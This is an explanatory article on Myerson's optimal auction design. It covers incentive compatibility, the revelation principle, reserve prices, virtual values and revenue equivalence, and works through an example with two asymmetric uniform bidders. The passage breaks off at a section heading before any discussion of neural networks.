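# Myerson's optimal auctions and the neural networks built on them

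## The seller's problem and the terms used to state it

An optimal auction is the selling procedure that brings a seller the highest expected revenue when only the bidders know what the item is worth to them. In *Optimal Auction Design*, the economist Roger Myerson (1981) worked out this procedure for a single item, including when the seller expects more from some bidders than from others. His solution extends to several identical units but not to several different items, for which almost no exact solutions are known. Since 2017 researchers have used the same auction model as Myerson and trained neural networks to find good auctions for cases the theory doesn't solve. Some of these networks have Myerson's mathematics, or a later characterization by Jean-Charles Rochet, built into their architecture.

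### The model

A seller has one indivisible item and faces n bidders. Bidder i has a *value* v_i, the most that bidder would pay for the item, which only that bidder knows. The seller knows the distribution F_i that v_i comes from, with density f_i, where F_i(v) is the probability that bidder i's value is v or less. The distributions may differ between bidders, as they would if a museum and a small dealer wanted the same picture. Bidders hold the same beliefs about each other as the seller holds about them. The seller wants the highest expected revenue and gets nothing from keeping the item, though Myerson also allows the seller a positive value for it. The basic theory takes the F_i as known, but in practice a seller has to estimate them from data.

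This model assumes that bidders' values are private, meaning that learning a rival's value would not change one's own, and independent, meaning that one bidder's value carries no information about another's. In Myerson's example of a painting, how much a bidder enjoys looking at it is private, but whether it is an old master or a copy is not, because a rival's low estimate suggests it may be a copy. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) calls this setting analytically useful but rare in practice, and inappropriate for any object whose resale value matters. This limits the theory, because correlated values lead to very different optimal auctions.

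Bidders are also risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. A bidder with value v who gets the item with probability x and pays p on average has utility v·x − p. The optimal auction depends on this assumption. Maskin and Riley (1984), in *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, showed that when buyers dislike risk, a sealed-bid auction in which winners pay their own bids raises more than an ascending auction, and neither is optimal. The seller can profit from insuring eager buyers and from exposing low bidders to risk, which discourages eager buyers from bidding low.

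### Allocation and payment rules

In the simplest kind of auction, each bidder reports one number as their value for the item, and the auction applies two rules to these reports. The *allocation rule* x gives each bidder i a probability x_i of receiving the item. These probabilities are never negative and add up to at most 1; if they add up to less, the seller sometimes keeps the item. The *payment rule* p sets the amount p_i that each bidder i pays, and it may charge losers too. Expected revenue is the average of p_1 + … + p_n over the values the bidders might have.

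Recent papers, including *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026), use x for the allocation and p for the payments, the reverse of Myerson's notation.

### Truthful bidding

A seller who asks for values needs some reason to believe the answers. An auction is *dominant-strategy incentive compatible* (DSIC) if reporting one's true value is best whatever the others report. Write w for the list of the other bidders' reports. The condition is that, for every bidder i, every true value v_i, every possible false report b and every w,

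v_i · x_i(v_i, w) − p_i(v_i, w) ≥ v_i · x_i(b, w) − p_i(b, w).

The standard example is the *second-price auction*, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey gave the first theoretical analysis of it in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), but *Vickrey Auctions in Practice* (Lucking-Reiley, 2000) traces its use to nineteenth-century stamp sales.

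A bidder whose value is 0.7 faces rivals whose highest bid is m. A bid of 0.7 wins whenever m is below 0.7, at a price of m. Lowering the bid to 0.5 changes the outcome only if m lies between 0.5 and 0.7, in which case the bidder loses an item that would have brought a gain of 0.7 − m. Raising the bid to 0.9 changes the outcome only if m lies between 0.7 and 0.9, in which case the bidder wins but pays more than 0.7. So the bidder cannot gain from either change and may lose. The key, according to *The Unity of Auction Theory* (Maskin, 2004), is that a winner's payment does not depend on the winner's own bid. But if the winner paid the third-highest bid, Vickrey noted, bidders would do best to bid somewhat above their values, by an amount that depended on what the others were doing.

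Vickrey also saw a practical benefit in that bidders need only work out what the item is worth to them, without researching their rivals. He recognized that his argument depends on bidders not colluding, and that a dishonest seller could insert a false bid just below the highest one. He proposed that a trustworthy third party receive and certify all the bids.

*Bayesian incentive compatibility* (BIC) is a weaker condition. It requires only that truthful reporting be best on average over the other bidders' possible values, when they report truthfully too. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], so every value in that range is equally likely, and the higher bidder wins and pays half of their own report. Against a truthful rival, a report of b wins with probability b, so a bidder with value v has an expected payoff of (v − b/2)·b, which is largest at b = v. With v = 0.8, a truthful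 report yields 0.32 on average, while a report of 0.6 or 1 yields 0.30. The auction is therefore BIC, but it is not DSIC, because if this bidder knew that the rival had reported 0.2, a report of 0.21 would win the item for about 0.105, while a truthful report would cost 0.40.

Every DSIC auction is also BIC, so the best DSIC auction can never earn more than the best BIC one, as *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* (2024) explains. By convention, an unqualified "optimal auction" means the best BIC auction. For one item and independent private values, the best DSIC and BIC auctions earn the same revenue, because the auction Myerson found to be best among all BIC auctions is also DSIC. Their revenues can differ in other settings, so it matters which notion a given result uses.

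### Voluntary participation

*Individual rationality* requires that a truthful bidder never expect to lose by taking part. Without this constraint, the seller could charge every bidder an arbitrarily large amount. Myerson required it to hold for each value a bidder might have, on average over the other bidders' values. The stricter *ex post* version requires that a truthful bidder never lose, whatever the others' values are. A second-price auction satisfies the ex post version because losers pay nothing and a truthful winner pays at most their value.

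*Optimal Auctions* (Riley and Samuelson, 1981) describes a "sad loser" auction, in which no bidder expects to lose on average but some can lose ex post. Two bidders have values uniform on [0,1], and each can enter by paying a fee of 1/4 and naming a bid. The higher bidder gets the item and doesn't pay the bid; the lower bidder forfeits theirs. In equilibrium, bidders with values under 1/2 stay out. The rest make bids that rise more and more steeply with their values, without limit as the value approaches 1. A bidder with value 0.9 bids 2.8 and expects a gain of 0.28, but one time in ten loses both the bid and the entry fee. In practice, some losing bidders would probably default.

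### The revelation principle

A seller could ask bidders for their values, but could also run several rounds, charge fees, lower the price until someone accepts it, or invent a new format, and the bidders' choices could be arbitrarily complicated. The *revelation principle* narrows the search to auctions in which bidders only report their values and truth-telling is an equilibrium. For any equilibrium of any auction game, there is an auction of this kind that gives the seller and every bidder the same expected utility.

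The seller can replace the original game with one in which she asks each bidder for a value, works out what a bidder with that value would have done in the original equilibrium, does it on the bidder's behalf, and carries out the result. If everyone tells the truth, the outcome is the same as before. No bidder can gain by lying, because a lie would make the seller play the strategy of a bidder with a different value, which the bidder could have played in the original game. If that were profitable, the bidder could have gained in the original game by "lying to himself", as Myerson put it, and the original strategies would not have formed an equilibrium.

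The half-price auction above is an example of this. Vickrey showed that in an ordinary *first-price auction*, where the winner pays the winning bid, n bidders with values uniform on [0,1] each bid (n − 1)/n times their value in equilibrium, so two bidders each bid half their value. If the seller does the halving for them, truthful reporting is best on average. The same construction turns a game with dominant strategies into a DSIC auction.

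After this step the seller's problem is to choose the functions x and p that maximize expected revenue, subject to incentive compatibility, individual rationality and the limit of one item. The Nobel Prize's public account of the field, *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), traces the first version of the revelation principle to Allan Gibbard in 1973, and its extension to Bayesian equilibrium to several researchers, including Myerson, in 1979. It also notes that a mechanism may have worse equilibria than the intended one, which the revelation principle does not remove. This is less of a worry for a DSIC auction, because a truthful bidder doesn't need to guess what the others will do.

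### What a reserve price adds

The second-price auction is efficient because it always gives the item to the bidder who values it most, but it is not optimal for the seller. Maskin restates a theorem that any efficient DSIC auction must charge the winner the second-highest bid, plus an amount for each bidder, winner or not, that does not depend on that bidder's own report. A bidder with value zero gains nothing from the item, so ex post individual rationality keeps that extra amount at zero or below. To earn more than the second-price auction brings, the seller must therefore sometimes withhold the item or give it to a bidder who does not value it most.

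The simplest way to withhold the item is to set a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. In a second-price auction with a reserve of 1/2 and two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], if only one bidder meets the reserve, that bidder pays 1/2.

| Values | Probability | Average revenue without a reserve | Average revenue with a reserve of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 (no sale) |
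| One below, one above | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Both above 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All cases together | 1 | 1/3 | 5/12 |

Revenue rises by 25 percent, from 1/3 to 5/12, although the item goes unsold a quarter of the time. The gain comes entirely from the middle row, where the winner pays the reserve instead of a lower second bid.

For a general reserve r, the same three cases give an expected revenue of 1/3 + r² − (4/3)r³. Its slope, 2r − 4r², is zero at r = 1/2, where revenue is highest. Even a small reserve raises revenue, because r² is larger than (4/3)r³ when r is small. Riley and Samuelson explain why this holds for distributions in general. A reserve slightly above the seller's own value loses a sale only if every bidder's value falls in a narrow band, and that sale would have been worth little. But the reserve raises the price whenever just one of two bidders has a value in that band.

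More surprisingly, the best reserve does not depend on the number of bidders, as long as their values all come from the same distribution. In Myerson's version of the example, with values uniform on [0,100], the reserve is 50 for any number of bidders n, and the chance that nobody meets it is (1/2)^n. That chance is about one in a thousand with ten bidders and one half with a single bidder. With a single bidder, the auction is equivalent to a fixed price of 50, which earns 25 on average. If the seller always sold to that bidder, the seller would earn nothing, since any positive report would win.

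Riley and Samuelson point out that if no one bids, the seller still has an item that somebody would pay for, so the obvious next step is to lower the reserve and try again. Bidders who expect this will hold back in the first round, and the seller will earn less. The expected revenue of 5/12 therefore requires a seller who can credibly refuse to offer the item again at a lower price.

Riley and Samuelson considered several other auctions for these two bidders, and none earned more than 5/12. A first-price auction with a reserve of 1/2, the sad loser auction, and a "Santa Claus" auction, in which the seller pays everyone who bids above the reserve, all earn 5/12. A matching auction, in which one bidder names a price and the other may take the item at that price, as tenants often can when their landlord sells the house, earns only 3/8. Riley and Samuelson proved that a suitable reserve is the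 best a seller can do within a broad family of auctions, those whose rules treat all bidders alike and give the item, if it is sold, to the highest bidder. For bidders whose distributions differ, they noted only that an optimal auction would have to treat them differently. Myerson's answer uses a quantity now called the *virtual value* and needs neither restriction on the rules.

### Before and around 1981

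Vickrey had compared existing auction formats but had not looked for the best possible one. He found that first-price, second-price, ascending and descending-clock auctions all bring the same expected revenue when bidders' values come independently from one common distribution, and that the ranking can go either way when the distributions differ. By Maskin's account, economists largely ignored this work for about fifteen years because game theory lacked a treatment of games whose players have private information, which John Harsanyi supplied in 1967 and 1968. Several people then worked out optimal auctions at nearly the same time. Riley and Samuelson credit the first discussion to a working paper by Milton Harris and Artur Raviv, which dealt with uniform beliefs. *Allocation Mechanisms and the Design of Auctions*, the version published by Raviv and Harris in 1981, showed that an auction related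 to the open ascending auction is optimal in a certain class of environments. Eric Maskin and John Riley circulated a paper in 1980. Myerson, to whom Robert Wilson had suggested the problem, submitted his paper in January 1979 and published it in February 1981, a few months before the other two. Riley and Samuelson, who learned of Myerson's paper after deriving their main result, called its approach "much more technically demanding" and acknowledged that it covered a broader class of auctions.

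## How truthful bidding turns revenue into virtual value

In a truthful auction the seller cannot choose the payments freely. Once she has decided who wins for each list of reports, truthfulness determines what each bidder pays on average, up to a constant. Myerson used this fact to remove the payments from the problem and write expected revenue in terms of the allocation alone, as the average virtual value of the winner. The virtual value of a bidder with value v is

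φ(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The derivation takes one bidder at a time. Suppose this bidder's value lies between a and b and has a positive density f there. Let X(v) be the bidder's probability of winning when reporting v, P(v) the average payment, and U(v) = v·X(v) − P(v) the utility from reporting v truthfully. For a BIC auction, X and P are averages over the other bidders' truthful reports. For a DSIC auction, the same algebra applies separately to each list w of the others' reports, with X(v) = x_i(v, w).

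### Why the allocation must be monotone

Take two possible values, s and v, with s < v. A bidder with value v who reports s gets v·X(s) − P(s). Since P(s) = s·X(s) − U(s), this equals U(s) + (v − s)·X(s), and truthfulness requires

U(v) ≥ U(s) + (v − s)·X(s).

A bidder with value s must not gain by reporting v either:

U(s) ≥ U(v) − (v − s)·X(v).

When we add the two lines, the utilities cancel and leave

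(v − s)·(X(v) − X(s)) ≥ 0.

Because v is larger than s, X(v) must be at least X(s). A bidder who raises their report therefore never lowers their chance of winning, and an allocation with this property is called *monotone*.

If a rule breaks this condition, no payments can make truthful bidding optimal for every bidder. Suppose, for example, that a bidder who reports 4 gets the item for certain, while a bidder who reports 6 gets it half the time. Getting the item for certain is worth 2 more than a half chance to a bidder with value 4, and 3 more to a bidder with value 6. The first bidder will therefore report truthfully only if the extra charge for certainty is at most 2, and the second only if it is at least 3.

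### The payment identity

The same two inequalities also put a floor and a ceiling on how fast utility rises:

(v − s)·X(s) ≤ U(v) − U(s) ≤ (v − s)·X(v).

*The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions* (Bulow and Roberts, 1989) explains this by comparing two bidders whose values differ by a small amount ε. The higher-value bidder can copy the other's behavior, win just as often, and gain ε more on each win.

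Now cut the range from a to v into steps of length δ and add up the inequality over all of them. The floor uses X at the bottom of each step and the ceiling uses X at the top. Because X never falls, the two totals differ by exactly δ·(X(v) − X(a)), which is at most δ. As the steps shrink, both totals approach the same integral:

U(v) = U(a) + ∫_a^v X(z) dz.

Substituting this into P(v) = v·X(v) − U(v) gives the *payment identity*:

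P(v) = v·X(v) − ∫_a^v X(z) dz − U(a).

The seller can still choose only U(a), the utility of a bidder with the lowest possible value. If U(a) is zero and the bidder wins exactly when the report exceeds a threshold t, the integral equals v − t for a winner, so the winner pays t. In a second-price auction, t is the highest rival bid.

The converse also holds: a monotone allocation together with the payment identity makes an auction truthful. A bidder with value v who reports s loses

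U(v) − [U(s) + (v − s)·X(s)] = ∫_s^v (X(z) − X(s)) dz.

If s is below v, the integrand is never negative. If s is above v, the integrand is never positive, but the integral runs from the higher number to the lower one, which reverses the sign. Either way, the bidder gains nothing by lying. Utility never falls as the value rises, so to ensure individual rationality the seller only needs to check that U(a) is at least zero.

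The half-price auction from the previous section is BIC but not DSIC, and it satisfies the identity only on average over the rival's reports. A bidder with value v wins with probability X(v) = v and pays v/2 after winning, so the average payment is v²/2, as the identity requires. For the identity to hold at each fixed rival report, every winner would have to pay the rival's report instead of v/2.

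kcb (2008), in *Preliminary notes on auction design*, gives the identity a geometric form. For each possible report s, the payoff U(s) + (v − s)·X(s) is a straight line in v with slope X(s). Truthful utility is the highest of these lines at every v, so it is a convex function whose slope is the winning probability. The counterpart of monotonicity for several items starts from the same picture.

### From payments to virtual values

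The seller's expected revenue from this bidder is the average of P(v) over the density f:

E[P] = ∫_a^b v·X(v)·f(v) dv − ∫_a^b [∫_a^v X(z) dz]·f(v) dv − U(a).

The middle term adds up X(z)·f(v) over all pairs in which z is below v. Taking the sum in the other order, with v running from z up to b for each z, gives the same total:

∫_a^b [∫_a^v X(z) dz]·f(v) dv = ∫_a^b X(z)·[∫_z^b f(v) dv] dz = ∫_a^b X(z)·(1 − F(z)) dz.

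Renaming z as v, and multiplying and dividing by f(v), turns the expected payment into

E[P] = ∫_a^b [v − (1 − F(v))/f(v)]·X(v)·f(v) dv − U(a) = E[φ(v)·X(v)] − U(a).

Each bidder's X_i is an average of x_i over the other bidders' values. Adding up the bidders therefore gives the revenue of the whole auction:

Expected revenue = E[φ_1(v_1)·x_1(v) + … + φ_n(v_n)·x_n(v)] − U_1(a_1) − … − U_n(a_n).

The first term is the expected virtual value of the winner, which counts as zero if the seller keeps the item. To maximize revenue, the seller sets every U_i(a_i) to zero.

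This formula reproduces the two revenues in the previous section's table. For a value uniform on [0,1], the virtual value is 2v − 1. The higher of two such values averages 2/3, so without a reserve the winner's virtual value averages 1/3. A reserve of 1/2 removes the sales in which both values are below 1/2. Those sales contributed −1/12, so removing them raises revenue from 1/3 to 5/12.

Payments and virtual values are equal only on average. kcb compares them value by value for one uniform bidder who faces a price of 1/2. A bidder with value 0.6 pays 0.5 and has a virtual value of 0.2, while one with value 0.9 also pays 0.5 and has a virtual value of 0.8. Both quantities average 1/4 when bidders who don't buy count as zero. Similarly, the reserve in the two-bidder example gains money when exactly one bidder meets it, but the gain in virtual value comes from refusing to sell when neither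 does.

### The price cut behind the subtracted term

The term (1 − F(v))/f(v) measures what the seller gives up to bidders with higher values when she sells to a bidder with value v. Suppose she faces one bidder and lowers her price from v by a small amount ε. She gains a sale at about v if the bidder's value lies in the narrow band just below the old price, which has probability ε·f(v). But she also gives a discount of ε to every bidder who would have paid the old price, and that happens with probability 1 − F(v). The net change is

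ε·f(v)·v − ε·(1 − F(v)) = ε·f(v)·φ(v).

The virtual value φ is the revenue gained per unit of extra sale probability. For a bidder whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, lowering the price from 0.60 to 0.59 raises revenue from 0.24 to 0.2419. Lowering it from 0.40 to 0.39 reduces revenue from 0.24 to 0.2379, because the discount to buyers who would have paid 0.40 loses more than the extra sales bring in. The best single price is the one at which φ is zero. If the distribution is regular, this is also the best reserve in an auction among bidders with that distribution. The best reserve doesn't change with the number of bidders because φ depends only on the bidder's own distribution.

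The discount can reduce a bidder's virtual value to zero. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (Bachrach, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a distribution on the range from a to 1 in which F(v) = 1 − a/v below 1 and the value is exactly 1 with probability a. At any price p in this range, the item sells with probability a/p, so every price has expected revenue a. Below 1, the density is a/v² and the subtracted term is v, so the virtual value is zero. Only a bidder with value 1 has a positive virtual value, because there are no bidders with higher values to receive a discount.

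### Virtual value as marginal revenue

Bulow and Roberts recognized this trade-off as the one a monopolist faces. They plotted each bidder's value on the price axis and the probability q = 1 − F(v) of exceeding it on the quantity axis, which gives something that looks like a demand curve. Selling with probability q requires the price v at which 1 − F(v) = q, and the *revenue curve* is price times quantity, R(q) = q·v. A small increase in q lowers the price at the rate 1/f(v), so the slope of the curve is

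R′(q) = v − q/f(v) = v − (1 − F(v))/f(v) = φ(v).

Virtual value is marginal revenue, the change in revenue from a slightly higher probability of sale. For a bidder whose value v is uniform on [0,1], a price of 1 − q sells with probability q, so R(q) = q·(1 − q) and R′(q) = 1 − 2q. *The Simple Economics of Approximately Optimal Auctions* (Alaei, Fu and colleagues, 2012) works through this case and recovers the virtual value 2v − 1 by substituting q = 1 − v.

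| Price v | Sale probability q | Revenue R(q) | Marginal revenue R′(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | −0.8 |

The slope of the revenue curve also gives a virtual value where a distribution has a point mass and therefore no density, and *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* (2022) uses it this way. In the distribution from Bachrach and colleagues, the curve rises with slope 1 until q reaches a, the probability of the top value, and is flat after that.

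In Bulow and Roberts's comparison, each bidder is like a separate market in which a monopolist can charge a different price, and the single item is like the monopolist's limited stock. The monopolist sends each unit to the market with the highest marginal revenue and stops when marginal revenue falls to zero. The auctioneer likewise gives the item to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue, or keeps it if none is positive. Both sellers need to prevent resale and keep a promise not to sell later at a lower price. The comparison fails if resale is possible, because economists usually assume that a monopolist's customers would resell in a competitive market, whereas the winner of an auction would have to bargain with another bidder.

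The revenue curve also gives a quick way to compute revenue. A monotone X works like a random price. If the winning probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 at value z, the bidder in effect faces a price of z with probability 0.2. The proof in Brown University's *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) computes the payment this way, multiplying each increase in the winning probability by the value at which it occurs and adding the results. A price of z earns z·(1 − F(z)), so a truthful auction's revenue from one bidder is an average of points on that bidder's revenue curve.

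In a second-price auction with two bidders from the same distribution, each bidder faces a price equal to the other's value, and the corresponding q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller therefore earns, on average, the area under R from each bidder. *Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) gives the total revenue as twice that area, and the optimal auction's revenue as twice the area under the lowest concave curve that never falls and never lies below R. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the area under R is 1/6, so the second-price auction earns 1/3. The other curve follows R up to its peak of 1/4 and stays there, so the area under it is 5/24 and the optimal auction earns 5/12.

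### Revenue equivalence

In the revenue formula, the payment rule appears only through the utilities of the lowest-value bidders. Two auctions therefore have the same expected revenue if two conditions hold in equilibrium:

- each bidder's chance of winning depends on their value in the same way in both auctions;
- each bidder with the lowest possible value expects the same utility in both.

This is the *revenue equivalence theorem*, which Myerson stated as a corollary. It covers auctions in which bidders shade their bids, because the revelation principle turns each into a truthful auction with the same outcomes. It relies on the other assumptions of the derivation, including risk neutrality and independent values.

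The theorem gives a quick way to find equilibrium bids. If n bidders have values uniform on [0,1] and the highest value wins, then X(v) = v^(n−1), and the payment identity gives P(v) = ((n − 1)/n)·v^n. In a first-price auction, only the winner pays, so the bid must be P(v)/X(v) = ((n − 1)/n)·v, as Vickrey found. In an *all-pay auction*, where losers pay their bids too, the bid is P(v), which is v²/2 for two bidders.

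Revenue equivalence also explains why three of Riley and Samuelson's unusual auctions all earned 5/12. Each gives the item to the bidder with the highest value, provided that value exceeds 1/2, and each gives a bidder with value zero an expected payoff of zero. Their matching auction earns less because it allocates the item differently. With a minimum price of 1/2, the first bidder never bids more than 1/2, so the second can take the item at that price even when the first values it more.

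When bidders' distributions differ, the first condition usually fails. The bidder with the highest value still wins a second-price auction, but in a first-price auction bidders may shade their bids by different amounts, so one with a lower value can win. According to Bulow and Roberts, the first-price auction earns more if the winner in those cases has a higher marginal revenue, on average, than the bidder with the highest value. Alaei and colleagues add that revenue equivalence doesn't hold for general preferences, which in their paper include multi-dimensional values, risk aversion and budgets.

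The theorem also needs values that fill an interval. Suppose a bidder's value is either 1 or 2, and the seller gives the item only to a bidder who reports 2. Any price between 1 and 2 makes this rule truthful, so the allocation no longer determines the revenue. A seller who wants the most revenue charges 2, the highest price that the incentive constraints allow. For finitely many values v_1 < v_2 < …, *Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* derives the corresponding virtual value:

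φ(v_k) = v_k − (v_{k+1} − v_k)·(1 − F(v_k))/f(v_k).

When values are discrete, the gap to the next value replaces the small price cut of the continuous case. At the highest value, 1 − F is zero, so the subtracted term is also zero. If a bidder's value is equally likely to be 1 or 2, the corresponding virtual values are 0 and 2. The seller then earns 1 on average, whether they sell to everyone at 1 or only to high bidders at 2.

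### Why the best auction is DSIC and needs no lotteries

The revenue formula applies to every BIC auction, including those that allocate the item by lottery. For each list of values, it multiplies each bidder's winning probability by their virtual value and adds the results. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, no lottery can make this sum larger than it would be if the seller gave the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or kept it when every virtual value is negative.

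This choice must also be monotone. If every distribution is *regular*, meaning that a bidder's virtual value rises with their value, then a winning bidder would still win with a higher value if the rivals' values stayed the same. BIC requires monotonicity only on average over the rivals' values. The seller can then charge each winner the lowest value that would still have won, and the converse of the payment identity makes the auction DSIC. As in a second-price auction, individual rationality holds ex post. This deterministic DSIC auction attains the highest revenue that the formula allows for any BIC auction. For distributions that are not regular, Myerson first irons the virtual values and reaches the same conclusion. *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) includes Myerson's optimal auction in a library of theorems verified by the proof checker Lean.

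*Discrete Single-Parameter Optimal Auction Design* treats the seller's problem as a linear program when bidders have finitely many possible values, and proves that any optimal DSIC auction is also optimal among BIC auctions. A deterministic optimal auction always exists in this setting because the corners of the set of monotone allocations consist only of zeros and ones.

These results concern maximum revenue, and a seller with a different aim may lose something by insisting on a deterministic DSIC auction. *Deterministic implementation in single-item auctions* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies two bidders whose values are 100, 10 or 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and enumerates all 19,683 deterministic allocation rules. Some deterministic BIC auctions achieve an average winner's value of 96.2275, counting no sale as zero, and a revenue of 85, but no deterministic DSIC auction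 achieves this combination. A seller interested only in revenue would not want it, because selling only at a price of 100 earns 96. The DSIC requirement is less restrictive if lotteries are allowed. According to Liu and colleagues, Alejandro Manelli and Daniel Vincent proved in 2010 that a DSIC auction can then reproduce the average winning probabilities of any BIC auction.

This kind of equivalence requires one-dimensional values. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, asked when every BIC mechanism has a DSIC counterpart that gives each participant the same expected utility and produces the same expected total value, whatever the number of participants and the available outcomes. With finitely many types and independent beliefs, this holds exactly when a single number per type captures all differences in how types compare prizes. A bidder's value for one item is such a number. The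 condition can fail only when there are at least three types and three prizes, and then almost every utility function fails it.

### Where each assumption enters

| Assumption | Where the derivation uses it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent values | A bidder who reports s faces the same X(s) and P(s) whatever their true value | A BIC auction can earn more than any DSIC one |
| One-dimensional values | Values have a single order, and the integral runs along it | Virtual values of this form no longer solve the problem in general |
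| Risk neutrality | Utility is v·X − P, so only averages matter | Revenue equivalence fails |
| Known F | The seller computes φ and chooses the allocation | The auction can remain truthful but may earn less |
| Values that fill an interval, with positive density | The steps shrink to an integral, and the last line divides by f | The discrete formula or the slope of R replaces φ |

The first inequality already depends on values being independent. If values were correlated, a bidder with value v and a bidder with value s would hold different beliefs about their rivals, so X(s) would not be the chance of winning with a report of s for both. The DSIC version avoids this problem because it takes the rivals' reports as given. With correlated values, the seller would compute virtual values from the distribution of v_i conditional on those reports, but the resulting auction would be the best only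 among DSIC auctions.

The seller uses F only to choose the allocation. Myerson pointed out that once the allocation rule is fixed, the densities do not appear in his payment rule. If the seller has the wrong densities, bidders still have no reason to lie or stay away, and she loses only revenue.

Bachrach and colleagues studied how much revenue a seller can guarantee when she knows much less than F. In their model, the bidders' values are drawn independently from one unknown distribution on [0,1]. If she knows only the average of the highest value, a second-price auction with a random reserve gives the best guarantee of any auction with voluntary participation. A fixed reserve would do badly if many values fell just below it, and randomizing spreads that risk over many possible reserves. If she knows only the average of the second-highest value, a second-price auction with no reserve gives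 the best guarantee. Both auctions are DSIC, so requiring dominant strategies again does not reduce the revenue she can guarantee.

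## Computing the optimal single-item auction for bidders who differ

Myerson's single-item theorem still holds when bidders have different value distributions, because the revenue formula adds up one virtual value per bidder, each computed from that bidder's own distribution. But the optimal auction is no longer equivalent to a familiar format, such as a second-price auction with one reserve for everybody, so the seller has to do a short computation to find it.

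### The procedure

Before the auction, the seller does three things for each bidder i:

1. She computes the virtual value φ_i(v) = v − (1 − F_i(v))/f_i(v).
2. She checks that φ_i rises over the whole range of values. If it falls anywhere, she irons it.
3. She finds the bidder's reserve, the lowest value at which φ_i is at least zero.

When the reports arrive, three steps remain:

4. She converts each report v_i into φ_i(v_i).
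5. She gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or keeps it if every virtual value is negative.
6. She charges the winner the lowest report that would still have won against the same rivals. Losers pay nothing.

In the regular case, the price in step 6 is the value at which the winner's virtual value equals the larger of zero and the highest rival virtual value. Every step works with functions of a single variable, which is why Myerson considered the computation straightforward. The seller needs to know each F_i, and errors in F_i reduce her revenue.

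If the seller values the item at v_0, she compares virtual values with v_0 instead of zero. As Bulow and Roberts point out, this raises every bidder's reserve and makes a sale less likely, but if the item still sells, the same bidder wins. The price changes only if the second-highest virtual value is below v_0.

For the test in step 2, differentiating φ gives

φ′(v) = 2 + (1 − F(v))·f′(v)/f(v)².

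The virtual value therefore rises wherever the density is rising, flat or falling slowly. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all pass. A distribution fails if its density drops sharply while many bidders still have higher values, which often happens when the seller cannot tell apart two groups of buyers, one much richer than the other. An equivalent test is to check that the revenue curve R(q) is concave.

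### A worked example

Bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's is uniform on [0,2]. For bidder 2, F(v) = v/2 and f(v) = 1/2, so the two virtual values are

φ_1(v) = 2v − 1 and φ_2(v) = 2v − 2.

The virtual values, 2v_1 − 1 for bidder 1 and 2v_2 − 2 for bidder 2, both rise with the bidder's value, so no ironing is needed. The reserves are 1/2 for bidder 1 and 1 for bidder 2. If both bidders meet their reserves, bidder 1 wins when its virtual value is larger, which happens when v_1 > v_2 − 1/2.

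Suppose bidder 1 reports 0.8 and bidder 2 reports 1.2. Their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so bidder 1 wins despite the lower report. Bidder 1 pays 0.7, the report at which its virtual value would equal bidder 2's. If bidder 2 had reported 0.9, its virtual value would have been −0.2, and bidder 1 would have paid only the reserve price of 0.5.

The seller could describe this auction to bidders without mentioning virtual values. She adds a bonus of 1/2 to bidder 1's bid, runs a second-price auction with a reserve of 1, and subtracts the bonus from the price if bidder 1 wins. For any two uniform distributions with upper endpoints b_1 and b_2, φ_i(v) = 2v − b_i, so the bonus is half the difference between the upper endpoints.

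The expected revenue is the average of the higher virtual value, counted as zero when both are negative. Here φ_1 is uniform on [−1,1] and φ_2 is uniform on [−2,2]. The probability that neither exceeds t is (1 + t)(2 + t)/8 for t between 0 and 1, and (2 + t)/4 for t between 1 and 2. Integrating the probability that at least one exceeds t gives

∫_0^1 [1 − (1 + t)(2 + t)/8] dt + ∫_1^2 [1 − (2 + t)/4] dt = 25/48 + 1/8 = 31/48.

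Adding up the payments directly gives the same total: bidder 1 pays 8/48 on average and bidder 2 pays 23/48.

Without a reserve, a second-price auction earns the expected value of the lower of the two values, which is 5/12. With a common reserve r of at most 1, it earns 5/12 + (3/4)r² − (2/3)r³, which is highest at r = 3/4. That reserve is too high for bidder 1 and too low for bidder 2. The seller earns more by first dropping any bidder who bids below their own reserve and then running a second-price auction among those who remain. With these two bidders, that amounts to offering bidder 2 the item at 1 and, if bidder 2 refuses, offering it to bidder 1 at 1/2.

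| Auction | Expected revenue |
|---|---|
| Second-price, no reserve | 5/12 ≈ 0.417 |
| Second-price, common reserve of 3/4 | 107/192 ≈ 0.557 |
| Second-price, separate reserves of 1/2 and 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Optimal auction | 31/48 ≈ 0.646 |

Most of the gain comes from the reserves. The bonus for bidder 1 adds only 1/48, about 3 percent of the total.

Jin, Lu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Tight Approximation Ratio of Anonymous Pricing* that, when bidders' value distributions are regular, a seller who posts the same price to every bidder can earn at least 1/2.62, or about 38 percent, of the optimal auction's revenue. They also proved that no better guarantee is possible with a single price. The 38 percent guarantee also holds for a second-price auction with that price as the reserve for every bidder, because the auction sells in the same cases and never for less. In this example, the best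 single price is about 0.816 and earns 0.544, or 84 percent of the optimum.

### Why the stronger bidder is handicapped

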